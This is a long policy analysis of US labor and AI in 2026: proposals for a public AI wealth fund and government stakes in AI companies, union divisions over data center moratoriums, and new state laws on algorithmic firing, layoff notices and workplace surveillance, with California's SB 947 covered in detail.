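A donation avoids these questions only if companies are free to refuse, and Intel's directors were not sure they could. In December, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reported that, besides the warning that rejection would "have consequences," the company's board papers advised directors to consider the "benefits of having a friend in this administration."

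Another objection is that a fund that owns only AI companies is a risky bet on one industry. Such a fund is also an odd choice for a government deeply in debt, since countries usually create them to invest a surplus, as Axios noted. OpenAI's April paper avoided part of the problem by proposing a fund that would also invest in companies that use AI.

But there is a case for concentrating the fund in AI companies if its purpose is to protect workers. If AI replaced millions of people and made its developers enormously rich, the fund would grow just when those people needed it. A fund spread across the whole economy would gain less. The protection would fail if AI companies disappointed their investors and the crash caused a recession, because workers would then lose their jobs and much of their payment at the same time.

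Ordinary savers would also bear part of the cost of the shares, as Axios pointed out, because retirement accounts and public pension funds own stock in these companies. Suppose a nurse has $100,000 saved for retirement, a third of it in AI companies. The new shares would cut that third from about $33,000 to $17,000, and at $1,000 a year she would need almost 17 years of payments to make up the loss. A couple with two children and the same savings would need just over four years, because each of them would receive a payment. People with no savings would gain from the first check. The plan would help most of the people Sanders is worried about, but union members with good pensions could reasonably ask how it would affect them.

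Another concern is that Anthropic and OpenAI may want government stakes as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit, according to Zuckerman in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* A government that owned shares might regulate the companies less strictly, restrict Chinese rivals more tightly, or rescue a company that was failing. For a company worth $1 trillion, giving up 5% might be a low price for all three benefits.

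This explanation fits Altman's offer better than Anthropic's behavior. Anthropic had suggested national funds with stakes in AI, but as of June the administration had not discussed equity with the company, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, emphasized taxes more. In an essay that month, he wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for a basic income. He gave investment accounts for everyone as another possibility.

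Sanders's bill partly addresses the concern by forbidding the fund to bail out a failing AI company, though Congress could still bail one out with other money. The size of the stake matters more, because few investors would give away half a company to insure the other half, and Altman's refusal of 50% suggests that OpenAI would not.

### Where things stood in December 2026

By December, the government had acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, including chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Wilkins and Tucker had counted about two dozen in July, though the two counts may use different rules. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies at the center of the June debate, had announced no such deal.

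Trump had turned his attention to Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips. Senior White House officials told Semafor that his comments about a stake "should be taken seriously." But he had not taken the idea to the company, and nobody had published a size, price or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026). It was also unclear whether the government would pay for the shares. If it paid the market price, the public would gain only if the price rose, and taxpayers would be risking their own money, which neither Sanders's plan nor Altman's would require.

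An Nvidia deal would also raise concerns about political control. Primack wrote that Trump had leverage over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and had already shown that he could bully the company's board. CBS News reported that Trump owned millions of dollars in Nvidia shares while pushing for Huang's reinstatement. Primack expected Congress to examine any deal closely, because members of both parties were frustrated with Huang and the White House. Lutnick had agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee, backed out, and then agreed again after its chairman, Tim Scott, threatened a subpoena.

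Sanders's Senate bill, S. 4825, had made little visible progress. It had no cosponsors when he introduced it. He told reporters in June that he was talking to other senators but named no allies. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

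Meanwhile, Anthropic filed for a Nasdaq listing on October 26, and OpenAI's public offering was now expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*. A listing would make a stake easier to value because the market would set a price every day. For a private company, Sanders's bill relies on recent transactions or a Treasury estimate.

A listing would also make a gift harder to arrange. Before listing, a company can ask a fairly small group of investors to give up 5%. Afterward, any of thousands of shareholders could sue the directors for giving away part of the company, as Intel's shareholder did. OpenAI still had time to make its gift before listing and tell investors about it in advance, but Anthropic had less time.

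Voting power is another difficulty. Anthropic has five classes of stock, and Mowshowitz concluded that its founders would largely run the company indefinitely through a special class. A gift of 5% in ordinary shares would therefore give the government very little say. Sanders's tax would give the public an equal part of the special class too, and investors who bought Anthropic shares because its founders controlled it would then own part of a very different company.

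Anthropic's filing also showed how much any future public shareholder could gain or lose. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz put the total computing commitments at about $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand, and attributed a reported loss of $80 billion to accounting rules that applied because the company's value had risen. Those commitments could make the shares far more valuable if demand for AI kept growing, but if demand stalled, Anthropic would still owe the money, and its creditors would have a claim on the company's assets before any public fund.

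Anthropic warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A government stake might reduce that risk by giving officials a reason to want the company to succeed, but it might also give a hostile president another way to pressure it.

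## March to December 2026: unions divide over data centers

Unions said little in public about Sanders's AI wealth fund, but they disagreed over another of his bills. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause data center construction until federal safeguards were in place, as Arria reported in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (2026). Electricians stood to lose work if it passed, while nurses hoped it would slow the rollout of software their hospitals were buying. The AFL-CIO included both groups and needed a position that neither would campaign against.

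### Why construction unions want the work

Data centers are a small part of US construction. Private spending on them was $50 billion in April 2026 (presumably an annual rate, as is usual in Census Bureau construction reports), or 2.3% of all construction spending, according to bureau figures in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). They matter so much to the building trades because other work was shrinking. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending fell by nearly 8% in the year to June, according to Mills Rodrigo's *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (2026). In July, data center spending reached a record $6.5 billion for the month and accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction.

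Electricians gain the most from data center construction. Their union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), has about 900,000 members. IBEW's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026) counted more than 1,600 data centers under construction in May and estimated that electrical subcontractors receive 45% to 70% of a typical data center's construction cost. That is at least $450 million on a $1 billion building, though some of it pays for equipment.

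The work is also concentrated in a few places. Hsu (2026) reported that around Labor Day, close to half of the work at IBEW Local 26, in the Washington, D.C., area, was at data centers. One fourth-year apprentice there, who was saving for a house, earned $43 an hour and had just moved up to 60 hours a week. With 20 overtime hours at time and a half, he would make about $3,000 a week before tax, and some of his overtime paid double.

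Some workers on these sites are less pleased. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) drew on interviews with members of nine union locals that build data centers. An apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, where data centers make up 60% of her local's work, said the sites had almost no fully trained electricians to teach her. A steward in California described 58-hour weeks in spaces so crowded that people yelled at each other to move ladders. Both used false names because union officers did not want members to criticize the projects publicly. Nine locals cannot represent the whole industry, but the interviews give reason to doubt that union officers who praise data centers speak for all their members.

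Nurses don't benefit directly from the data center boom, as electricians do. Hsu and Martin reported that National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union, was holding rallies a couple of years earlier against hospital software that calculates how many hours of nursing care are needed. Leaders of the flight attendants' union and the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU) also wanted limits on data centers, and Labor Notes found that these unions were mostly worried about surveillance, automation and the use of AI against unions. "One loses, the other might gain," said Arthur Wheaton, a labor scholar at Cornell, in Bomey's *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026).

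### The partnerships with AI companies

The construction unions formed a formal partnership with OpenAI two weeks before Sanders introduced his bill. Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), and Sam Altman announced it on March 11 as a plan to expand apprenticeships. NABTU (2026) also listed "project entitlement," the developers' term for getting official permission to build, among the subjects on which they would work together.

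OpenAI committed $1.5 million to training and recruitment, according to the builders' association GBCA in *OpenAI Partners with Building Trades to Support AI Infrastructure Growth*. This was a small sum for NABTU's unions and their contractors, who spend more than $2.5 billion a year on training, or about $1.5 million every five hours. Jobs were worth far more to the unions. In April, NABTU announced a labor agreement for a data center campus that OpenAI and Oracle planned in Michigan, with 2,500 construction jobs, according to NABTU's *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement*.

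OpenAI needed workers too, since it estimated that its plans for 2030 would take about 20% more skilled tradespeople than existed. Construction unions also helped it politically, because they can fill a city council meeting with local supporters of a project, which an executive from California cannot easily do. "It's helpful to have us in the room," NABTU's chief of staff, Mike Monroe, told Bloomberg Law.

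Other companies followed. Microsoft and NABTU offered construction workers free courses on using AI, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026). In August, NABTU signed a memorandum with the investment firm BlackRock and a group that finances AI infrastructure. BlackRock (2026) said the group's list of expected projects would help the unions plan for future labor needs. Such a list is useful because unions must decide how many apprentices to take on years before they know whether there will be work for them.

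In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced an academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers in AI. The Real News Network cited the deal as an example of AI companies encouraging support for AI within organized labor. This is a reasonable suspicion, but the union still called for its "tech tax" on its partners' industry.

### From Sanders's April event to the electricians' memo

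About half a dozen leaders of AFL-CIO unions stood with Sanders in April when he called on Congress to pass the moratorium. Only the leaders of National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants explicitly supported a slowdown. Jamie Brown of the nurses' union called the growth of AI data centers a public health, environmental and workers' rights crisis.

The nurses' union formally endorsed the bill. The flight attendants' union had not done so by mid-June, according to Bloomberg Law, although its president, Sara Nelson, wanted to "slow down and have some regulation in place." In August, Arria listed the flight attendants' union among the bill's backers. The union may have endorsed it by then, or Arria may have treated Nelson's support as an endorsement.

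Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, attended the same event but told reporters in May, "We did not call for the moratorium." She said her union wanted safeguards and was deferring to the AFL-CIO. The American Association of University Professors, an AFT affiliate, had endorsed the moratorium.

In May the IBEW asked its members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction and gave them a toolkit for contacting their representatives. Its memo said a ban would "eliminate critical opportunities for union workers." The union also asked members to call for strong labor standards on data center projects and for owners to pay enough to protect other electricity customers. Erica Fein, the union's legislative director, said its list of data center principles had drawn the most responses the union had ever had from Congress.

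Unions were already affecting state bills. In Maine, they supported a proposal to study restrictions on data centers but withdrew their support after legislators added a temporary ban (Plautz, 2026, *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*). Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill.

Colorado's bill would have imposed clean energy requirements and other restrictions on data centers. Climate Jobs Colorado, a coalition that includes the AFL-CIO, argued that the bill would make Colorado the hardest state to build in and could push projects into Wyoming, where they might burn fossil fuels. The sponsor, Democratic state senator Cathy Kipp, added tax breaks to win over the unions. They still opposed the bill, and she withdrew it in May. Plautz quoted her as saying, "We worked our butts off to give them what they said they wanted."

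### The compromise at the convention

A month later, delegates in Minneapolis adopted the AFL-CIO's Resolution 7, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow*, which included a section on "responsible data center growth" with five demands.

The first demand was for union labor at every stage of making, building, operating, guarding and maintaining data centers and the power systems and supply chains behind them, all in the United States. This went further than NABTU's partnerships, which mostly concerned construction, and could benefit workers such as security guards after a data center was finished. Delegates acknowledged that some of the people who support data centers had no union or lacked good wages and benefits.

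Delegates also wanted data centers to pay their fair share of energy and water costs. For example, a data center may need a new substation and power lines that cost $100 million. If the utility recovers that money from all its customers, households help pay to connect a data center they may not want. Under the AFL-CIO's policy, state law would make the data center pay its share. Delegates also asked for protection for jobs in energy-intensive manufacturing, such as aluminum smelting, which could suffer if data centers drove up the price of power.

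Third, delegates demanded laws that make data centers conserve energy and water, but they set no limits on how much a data center could use. This left plenty of room for disagreements like the one in Colorado.

The convention left each state to decide what was fair on taxes. Companies would have to meet conditions, including labor standards and transparency, to keep a tax break. For example, if a state waived a 6% sales tax on $1 billion of servers, the owner would save $60 million and might have to repay it after breaking a promise about wages.

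The last demand was for "comprehensive transparency," though only "to the extent permitted by law." Owners and developers would also have to consult unions and communities and avoid burdening some groups more than others. Delegates did not say what developers must disclose or whether they must do so before local officials vote.

The five demands did not include a moratorium, and the data center section did not mention one. A nearby passage on electricity opposed "false solutions that throttle much-needed investment in the power sector." That could cover a ban on data centers, whose demand for electricity is a major reason to build power plants, but the wording is unclear. But Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO and other union leaders told Axios that they did not support the Sanders bill. Lynch argued that unions could help build data centers responsibly and that hospitals and universities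 needed them.

The result was close to what the electricians had requested in May. Other parts of Resolution 7 included the demands for AI guardrails that the nurses and flight attendants wanted, but delegates did not make those guardrails a condition for building data centers. Under Sanders's bill, by contrast, construction could resume only once there were safeguards.

### Whether the choice is a false one

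Nelson told Bloomberg Law that the resolution fell short. She wanted all the unions "in one room" to discuss how AI was affecting their industries. She also thought unions should help design AI around people from the start instead of reacting to it or adding "labor provisions."

Shuler had answered this kind of criticism in April, two months before Nelson made it. Asked at the National Press Club about the split, she said people were presenting "a false choice" between workers and the environment or their communities, and that the right policies could benefit both.

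She was right about many of the local complaints. A developer can pay for its own power lines, use less water and hire union electricians. But these measures don't address the nurses' complaint. If a hospital uses software to justify understaffing a ward, it doesn't matter to the nurses whether union members built the data center that runs it. Lynch's defense of data centers would not reassure them either, because hospitals are the employers they worry about.

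A moratorium would not have solved that problem directly, because hospitals could have kept running their software in the more than 4,000 data centers the country already had. The better argument for a pause is that it would give AI companies a reason to accept workplace rules, since they could not expand until they did. But construction workers would bear much of the cost. The bill's supporters were asking them to give up paychecks in the hope of protecting other people's jobs.

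### The argument in the newspapers

Opposition to data centers grew quickly over the summer. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center found that the share of people who opposed having them nearby rose from 49% in March to 61% in July. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) reports that an August poll by Heatmap, a climate news outlet, put opposition at 75%. The Annenberg figures are better evidence of a trend, since the 75% came from a different pollster. New York's Democratic governor imposed the first statewide moratorium in July, and Texas's Republican governor paused new grid connections soon afterward.

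On August 21, Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of IBEW Local 26, defended data centers in a New York Times op-ed. He called them the best opportunity for blue-collar workers in generations and compared them to Roman aqueducts. He pointed out that streaming movies and banking online depend on data centers. If unions "reflexively say no," he argued, the jobs will go to states where unions are weaker.

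That last point works well against a ban in one state but less well against a national moratorium, which would leave companies no other state to move to, though they could build abroad. Even state bans may be harder to escape than Slaiman suggested, because companies want sites with cheap land and electricity near fiber-optic hubs and tech offices. By December, five states had suspended approvals and some 700 cities and counties had passed bans or pauses, according to Labor Notes.

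Tyler Turner, president of OPEIU, replied in the Guardian on September 14. Mills Rodrigo summarized Turner's argument as a call for labor to unite against data center construction because of the technology it makes possible. Slaiman had mostly defended the jobs and everyday services that data centers provide, so Turner could accept much of what Slaiman said about electricians and still disagree with his conclusion.

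A resolution before the August convention of AFSCME, the main union of state and local government employees, took a position between those of the two articles. Its sponsors, from Pennsylvania and Oregon, wanted governments to stop subsidizing data centers. They argued that the tax breaks lose more revenue than the data centers bring in. Lost revenue matters directly to AFSCME's members, whose wages come from taxes.

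AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026) shares the AFL-CIO's demands for good wages and apprenticeships but is stricter on secrecy and local control. Before winning approval, developers would have to report how much power and water they expected to use. Governments would prohibit nondisclosure agreements as far as the law allows, and residents would keep their say over whether to allow a data center. AFSCME and its affiliates "should consider supporting" state and local moratoriums where time is needed to study the effects. That is much milder than Sanders's bill, and it would let an AFSCME local support a pause in one county without asking electricians everywhere to stop work.

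The construction unions also differed among themselves. The Laborers' International Union of North America (LIUNA) praised Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's August order tightening the rules for data centers. LIUNA (2026) called it a national model and said growth "cannot come at the expense of our workers or communities."

### An alliance against moratoriums

In late September, five construction unions joined OpenAI, Blackstone, SoftBank and the data center operator QTS in a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance. The unions represented electricians, plumbers and pipefitters, sheet metal workers, ironworkers and insulators. According to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026), the group planned campaigns in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. It also planned to help state and local officials write standards for data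 centers in 2027 and hoped to avoid moratoriums in return.

Nichols said it was meant for the legislative fights of 2027 and the 2028 presidential race, not to flood the midterms with advertising. Even so, five weeks before the election, several AFL-CIO affiliates were now in a multimillion-dollar coalition with OpenAI while the federation was asking voters to stand up to technology companies.

The alliance's own poll found that 67% of respondents in Ohio had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18% had a favorable one. The numbers reversed when respondents were asked about data centers that pledged to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue. Like some questions in the AFL-CIO's AI poll, this one included benefits that few people would refuse. The result shows that Ohioans would like data centers that keep those promises, but many may doubt that a real one would.

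### What the AFL-CIO could not tell voters

By September, data centers had given the federation the AI issue it needed, one on which candidates disagreed. Nichols called them a "defining issue" of the midterms, with Democrats in key states attacking Republicans for supporting them. But the AFL-CIO could say less about them than about any other part of the AI debate. Its canvassers could tell homeowners that a data center should pay for its own power, but they had no federation policy to offer someone who wanted help stopping one planned nearby.

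The split also made it hard for candidates to follow the convention's call to choose between technology companies and working people, because there were working people on both sides. A Democrat who endorsed a moratorium would please the nurses but could lose the electricians' support. Some construction unions were threatening to withhold campaign support from politicians who opposed data centers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*.

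Mills Rodrigo argues that unions lost the chance to turn public anger at data centers into a stronger campaign against the spread of AI because they were divided. The success of the November ballot measures supports the claim that opposition to data centers was popular. It is less clear whether voters who disliked noise and higher electricity bills would also have joined unions in a fight over workplace software.

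Shortly before the election, Stephen Lerner, an organizer for five decades, made a broader case in the In These Times article *It's Time for Labor to Join the Fight Against Data Centers*. He believes unions grow when they join large popular movements, and he counted more than 340 data center protests in 42 states since January 2025. He also thinks the construction unions misjudge their own interests. Since the end of World War II, the share of construction workers in unions has fallen from about 80% to 11%, as the industry added almost 7 million jobs and union membership stayed around 1 million.

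Lerner attributes part of this decline to big projects. Union members move to the best-paid sites, where a special agreement guarantees union conditions for that project only. Nonunion contractors then take over the ordinary work the members leave behind. Lerner says this happened in Washington in the 1970s and 1980s, when construction of the Metro absorbed union workers, and that it could happen again with data centers.

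The mechanism is believable, but it depends on workers having other jobs to leave. With other private nonresidential construction shrinking, many electricians who turned down data center jobs might have had no other work. Todd Vachon of Rutgers University told Bloomberg Law that construction workers without projects are "basically on unemployment" until their benefits run out. Lerner's warning applies better to places such as Columbus, where a local gets most of its work from one kind of construction and will be in trouble if that construction stops.

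Defenders of the AFL-CIO's position can argue that it protected members who stood to lose jobs. Sanders's political adviser, Faiz Shakir, responded to that argument in June, saying that a short burst of good union jobs was not worth the "decimation of many, many long-term jobs," The Real News Network reported. Jason Shedlock of Maine's building trades council objects to dismissing construction work as temporary. "The construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs," he told Plautz. An electrician makes a career by moving from one building to the next, and a moratorium would interrupt that career even if each job was short.

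It is hard to say how many jobs the AFL-CIO saved by refusing to endorse a national moratorium, but it was probably few in 2026. The moratorium had little chance in a Republican Congress, with or without the federation's support. Unions had more influence in statehouses such as Maine's and Colorado's, where the building trades could help stop a bill even while other unions wanted stricter rules.

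Labor Notes reported that by December a few senior officers in the building trades had begun to compromise because local opposition was blocking projects the unions supported. In Maryland, local politicians put plans for a 2,100-acre data center site on hold even though the developer had promised a record $110 million for local schools and amenities.

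## June to December 2026: the campaign in the states and Congress

Unions that could not agree about data centers agreed much more easily on rules for AI at work. They took those rules mainly to state legislatures because, as Shuler had said in June, little was happening in Washington. Lynch, Ballantyne and Scherer were more partisan in *We need to protect workers from dangerous bossware technology*, writing that they could not expect the Trump administration to regulate software that monitors and manages employees, so state law had to.

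On September 24, 2026, Charles Wowkanech, president of the New Jersey state federation, launched a campaign for the Fair AI Regulations at Work Act outside the statehouse annex with three legislators, according to *Not Fired by a Robot* (Gelman, 2026). The campaign's website (FAIR Act NJ, 2026) signs up people the federation can later ask to take action. Wowkanech represented roughly a million union members, but both versions of the bill, S4075 and A4981, had been in committee since May.

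In Washington State, the labor council planned to pressure politicians it had helped elect. Under the Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools That Supplement Workers* (2026), an affected union can ask the council to take its demands to "labor-supported elected officials," such as the governor, who set public employees' working conditions. The council says 25-year-old language in state law keeps those employees from bargaining over new technology, so a union of state clerks needs the legislature's help before it can negotiate over it.

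California got the most attention. Earlier in 2026, Shuler went to Sacramento with union leaders from Iowa, Georgia, North Carolina and Nevada to press Governor Gavin Newsom on a package of AI bills, according to Particle.news' *Unions Tie 2028 Backing to Newsom’s Stance on AI Worker Protections*.

### What Newsom vetoed and what he signed

Unions had lost in California on October 13, 2025, when Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act," two days before the AFL-CIO published its eight principles. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone and required written notices to workers and job applicants about AI's use in employment decisions, the National Law Review reported. Employers would have had to send notices both before and after using the software, according to the CHRO Association's *California Passes Law Restricting Use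 of AI*.

Newsom complained of "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to "the most innocuous tools," according to HR Dive. He also thought upcoming rules from the state's privacy agency "partially covered" some uses of AI, but Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) noted that he did not explain to what extent. His complaint about the notices had some merit, since many businesses use simple software to sort applications, but it was a weak reason to reject the bill's separate ban on fully automated firing.

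The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, tried again in 2026 with SB 947. Newsom signed it on September 30 along with three other union-sponsored workplace bills. In a statement published by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), the AFL-CIO's state body, Shuler said the bills had survived "a massive corporate lobbying campaign."

The ban on fully automated firing also survived, but SB 947 is much narrower than SB 7. Employers must give notice only after disciplining or firing someone, and only if they relied mainly on software. Legislators also narrowed the bill during 2026. According to Mondaq, one version would have banned software that predicts workers' behavior and limited the use of personal data to set individual pay, but neither provision is in the final law. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue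 and replaced their right to 12 months of their own data with a right to a description of it.

They also changed "worker" to "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation," the usual term for cutting a driver off from an app. App drivers in California are generally independent contractors, so the law probably does not protect them.

Union pressure may have changed Newsom's mind, since Shuler had named him in June when she warned presidential hopefuls that they could lose labor's backing. But the new bill also dealt with most of his objections to the old one, so he could sign it without contradicting himself. Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, who had criticized his May executive order to prepare workers and businesses for disruption from AI, praised California as the first state to pass "meaningful legislation on AI in the workplace."

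### How a firing would work under SB 947

The law takes effect on July 1, 2027. Suppose that a month later, software at a nonunion warehouse in Fresno gives a worker the lowest productivity score on her shift and recommends firing her.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires an employer that relies "primarily" on such a score to have a human corroborate it, so her manager cannot simply approve the recommendation. If the reviewer learns that the software counted her three hours clearing a jammed conveyor as idle time, the company may not use the misleading score to fire her.

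A careless reviewer could miss this. The law allows the reviewer to check the score against the same data that produced it, and the scanner records would show the same three idle hours. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) told employers that the reviewer would need to look at evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The law lists these only as examples of what a reviewer may use, so a much lighter check could be legal.

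If the reviewer confirms the score, the company can fire her but must give her a separate written notice at the same time. In the notice, the company must say that it relied mainly on software and that a human corroborated the result, and tell her whom she can contact. She can also request a description of her own data, which might show the three idle hours. The company does not have to hear an appeal, although the AFL-CIO's principles called for one.

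She could then complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who can investigate, order temporary relief and fine the company. Public prosecutors can also bring a case. Once someone shows that the company used this kind of software, the company has to prove either that it did not rely mainly on the software or that it followed the rules. This would help her a great deal because the company holds nearly all the evidence.

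The fine under SB 947 is $500 per violation, less than a week's full-time pay at California's minimum wage. A large employer might find paying it cheaper than careful reviews, though the state can also ask a court for punitive damages. Workers can't sue under SB 947, but they would probably try the Private Attorneys General Act, an older California law that lets employees sue over many labor violations on the state's behalf.

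The biggest weakness is the word "primarily," which the law does not define. The company is the first to decide whether it applies. If the manager decides that the score was only one factor among several, the worker gets no notice and may never find out that software was involved, in which case she would have no reason to complain.

A union contract can replace these rules if it clearly waives them, sets out pay and working conditions, and protects workers from management by algorithm. An employer that wants its own review system therefore has a reason to bargain with a union over it.

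### Layoff notices and emotion tracking

SB 951 adds information to the layoff notices California already required. An employer with at least 75 people at a site must give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more of them within 30 days. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the notice must have "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top if AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs. It must also list the jobs lost, the tasks to be automated and the type of system.

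Workers get no extra time to find another job. An earlier version would have given them 90 days' notice and applied to layoffs of 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was fewer, according to Ogletree Deakins.

SB 951 may be more useful as a source of data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) warned that policymakers lacked reliable information on AI's part in layoffs and hiring freezes. The state will publish quarterly totals, which should be better than counts based on what companies choose to tell the press. But employers will still decide whether AI was a "substantial" cause, and an employer that fears bad publicity could blame weak sales instead. Hiring freezes require no notice, but the state's Employment Development Department must report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028.

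AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer employees' emotions or to collect data from their brains and nerves, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). A call center could not use software that judges from an agent's voice whether she is cheerful, but it could still time her calls. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce this law too, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

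Legislators also narrowed AB 1883. An earlier version, described in an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have stopped employers from inferring whether workers were engaged in protected activity, which includes union organizing. The final law leaves this out. SB 947 forbids employers to use software to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it. But neither law clearly bans software that only alerts a manager when someone says "union," one of the practices the AFL-CIO had singled out in its principles.

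The fourth law, AB 1331, generally prohibits surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It appears to cover only surveillance inside the bathroom, so a warehouse could probably still track how long a worker is away from her station.

A company can comply with SB 947 and still automate an entire department, but some less prominent laws protect jobs more directly by reserving some work for people. The California federation's list of bills that Newsom signed in September includes SB 928, which prevents California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and AB 2148, which requires public school employees to be people. AB 1609, sponsored by the Communications Workers of America, requires businesses to connect customers with a human representative within 15 minutes of a request.

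### Objections from employers

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, Xinhua reported. Costs are a fair concern for small firms, since SB 947 applies to employers of any size. A business with ten employees and no personnel department would have to find someone to review the software's recommendation and write the notice. It could avoid both tasks by doing what the unions wanted and not relying mainly on software when it fires people.

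State regulations against discrimination by automated systems had also applied to employers since October 2025, CDF Labor Law noted. SB 947 excuses employers from giving similar notices under other state laws, but they must still follow the privacy agency's rules.

Other objections apply more to earlier drafts than to the final laws. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) said AB 1883 would severely restrict productivity monitoring and let employees sue. The final version allows productivity monitoring unless it involves emotions or neural data. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* noted that the author's amendments had removed the right to sue.

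Unions and their allies answered that workers had almost no protection without the bills. Sen. Jerry McNerney said in a statement from his office that employers were using AI to raise productivity and cut costs with "no safeguards in place to prevent harm to workers." Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center said in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) that there were "literally no rules of the road." Both overstated the case slightly, because discrimination rules were already in force. But those rules would not help the Fresno worker, whose problem was a bad measurement and not her race or age.

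### Massachusetts, New York and Illinois

Massachusetts had been working for longer on a broader bill, the FAIR Act (H.77 in the House and S.35 in the Senate), which would regulate AI at work and limit electronic monitoring. Lynch supported the bill at a hearing in September 2025, according to the Massachusetts AFL-CIO's *Joint Committee on Advanced IT Hosts Hearing on bill to place guardrails*. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act fostering artificial intelligence responsibility* shows that the Senate version had reached the Ways and Means Committee by March 2026.

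On July 23, the bill's Senate sponsor, Dylan Fernandes, proposed a new chapter of state law as an amendment to an economic development bill (Massachusetts Legislature, *Senate No. 3211*, 2026). Legislators often try to rescue a stalled proposal by attaching it to a bill that leaders want to pass. Massachusetts still had no such law when Newsom signed California's, and Lynch said then that it was "time for Massachusetts to act."

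New York's unions backed the AI Labor Information Act (S8706B/A9581B), which would require employers with 50 or more workers to report each year to the state Department of Labor on how AI affects their workforce, according to the New York State AFL-CIO's *Legislative Alert* (2026). The reports would be public. The bill would let a company replace half its staff with software as long as it reported doing so, but the reports would also cover changes too small to trigger a layoff notice. In late August, the bill was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, and its sponsors gathered with union leaders in Rochester to urge her to sign it (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)).

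Illinois's governor signed HB 3773 in 2024, before the AFL-CIO's campaign began, and the law took effect in January 2026. It bars employers from using AI that discriminates in hiring, promotion, discipline or firing, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. The state's Department of Human Rights handles complaints. The law does not require a human to review a firing, so an employer would not violate it by relying on an AI score that is equally inaccurate for all workers.

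### The Teamsters and self-driving vehicles

The Teamsters, who left the AFL-CIO in 2005, co-sponsored three of the four California workplace laws, but they also have a more ambitious campaign. Bomey reported that their president, Sean O'Brien, wants to require a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and self-driving truck on the road. California legislators passed such a requirement for heavy trucks in 2023 and 2024, and Newsom vetoed it both times.

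A safety operator would preserve at least one job per vehicle, which would remove most of the savings that make driverless vehicles attractive. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Bomey that the "value proposition" of robotaxis was to get rid of the driver, and that this harmed public safety.

The companies also argue that human drivers kill and injure too many people to justify keeping them once the technology is safer. Chris Urmson, the chief executive of the self-driving truck company Aurora, called trucking "a very dangerous job" with many health problems. If driverless trucks prove safer, the Teamsters will have to defend keeping human operators mainly as a way to protect jobs. They could reasonably do so, but the companies could then offer to pay or retrain drivers instead of keeping them in the cab.

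### Laws for AI developers

Several other state laws regulate AI companies' most powerful models and are easy to confuse with the workplace laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

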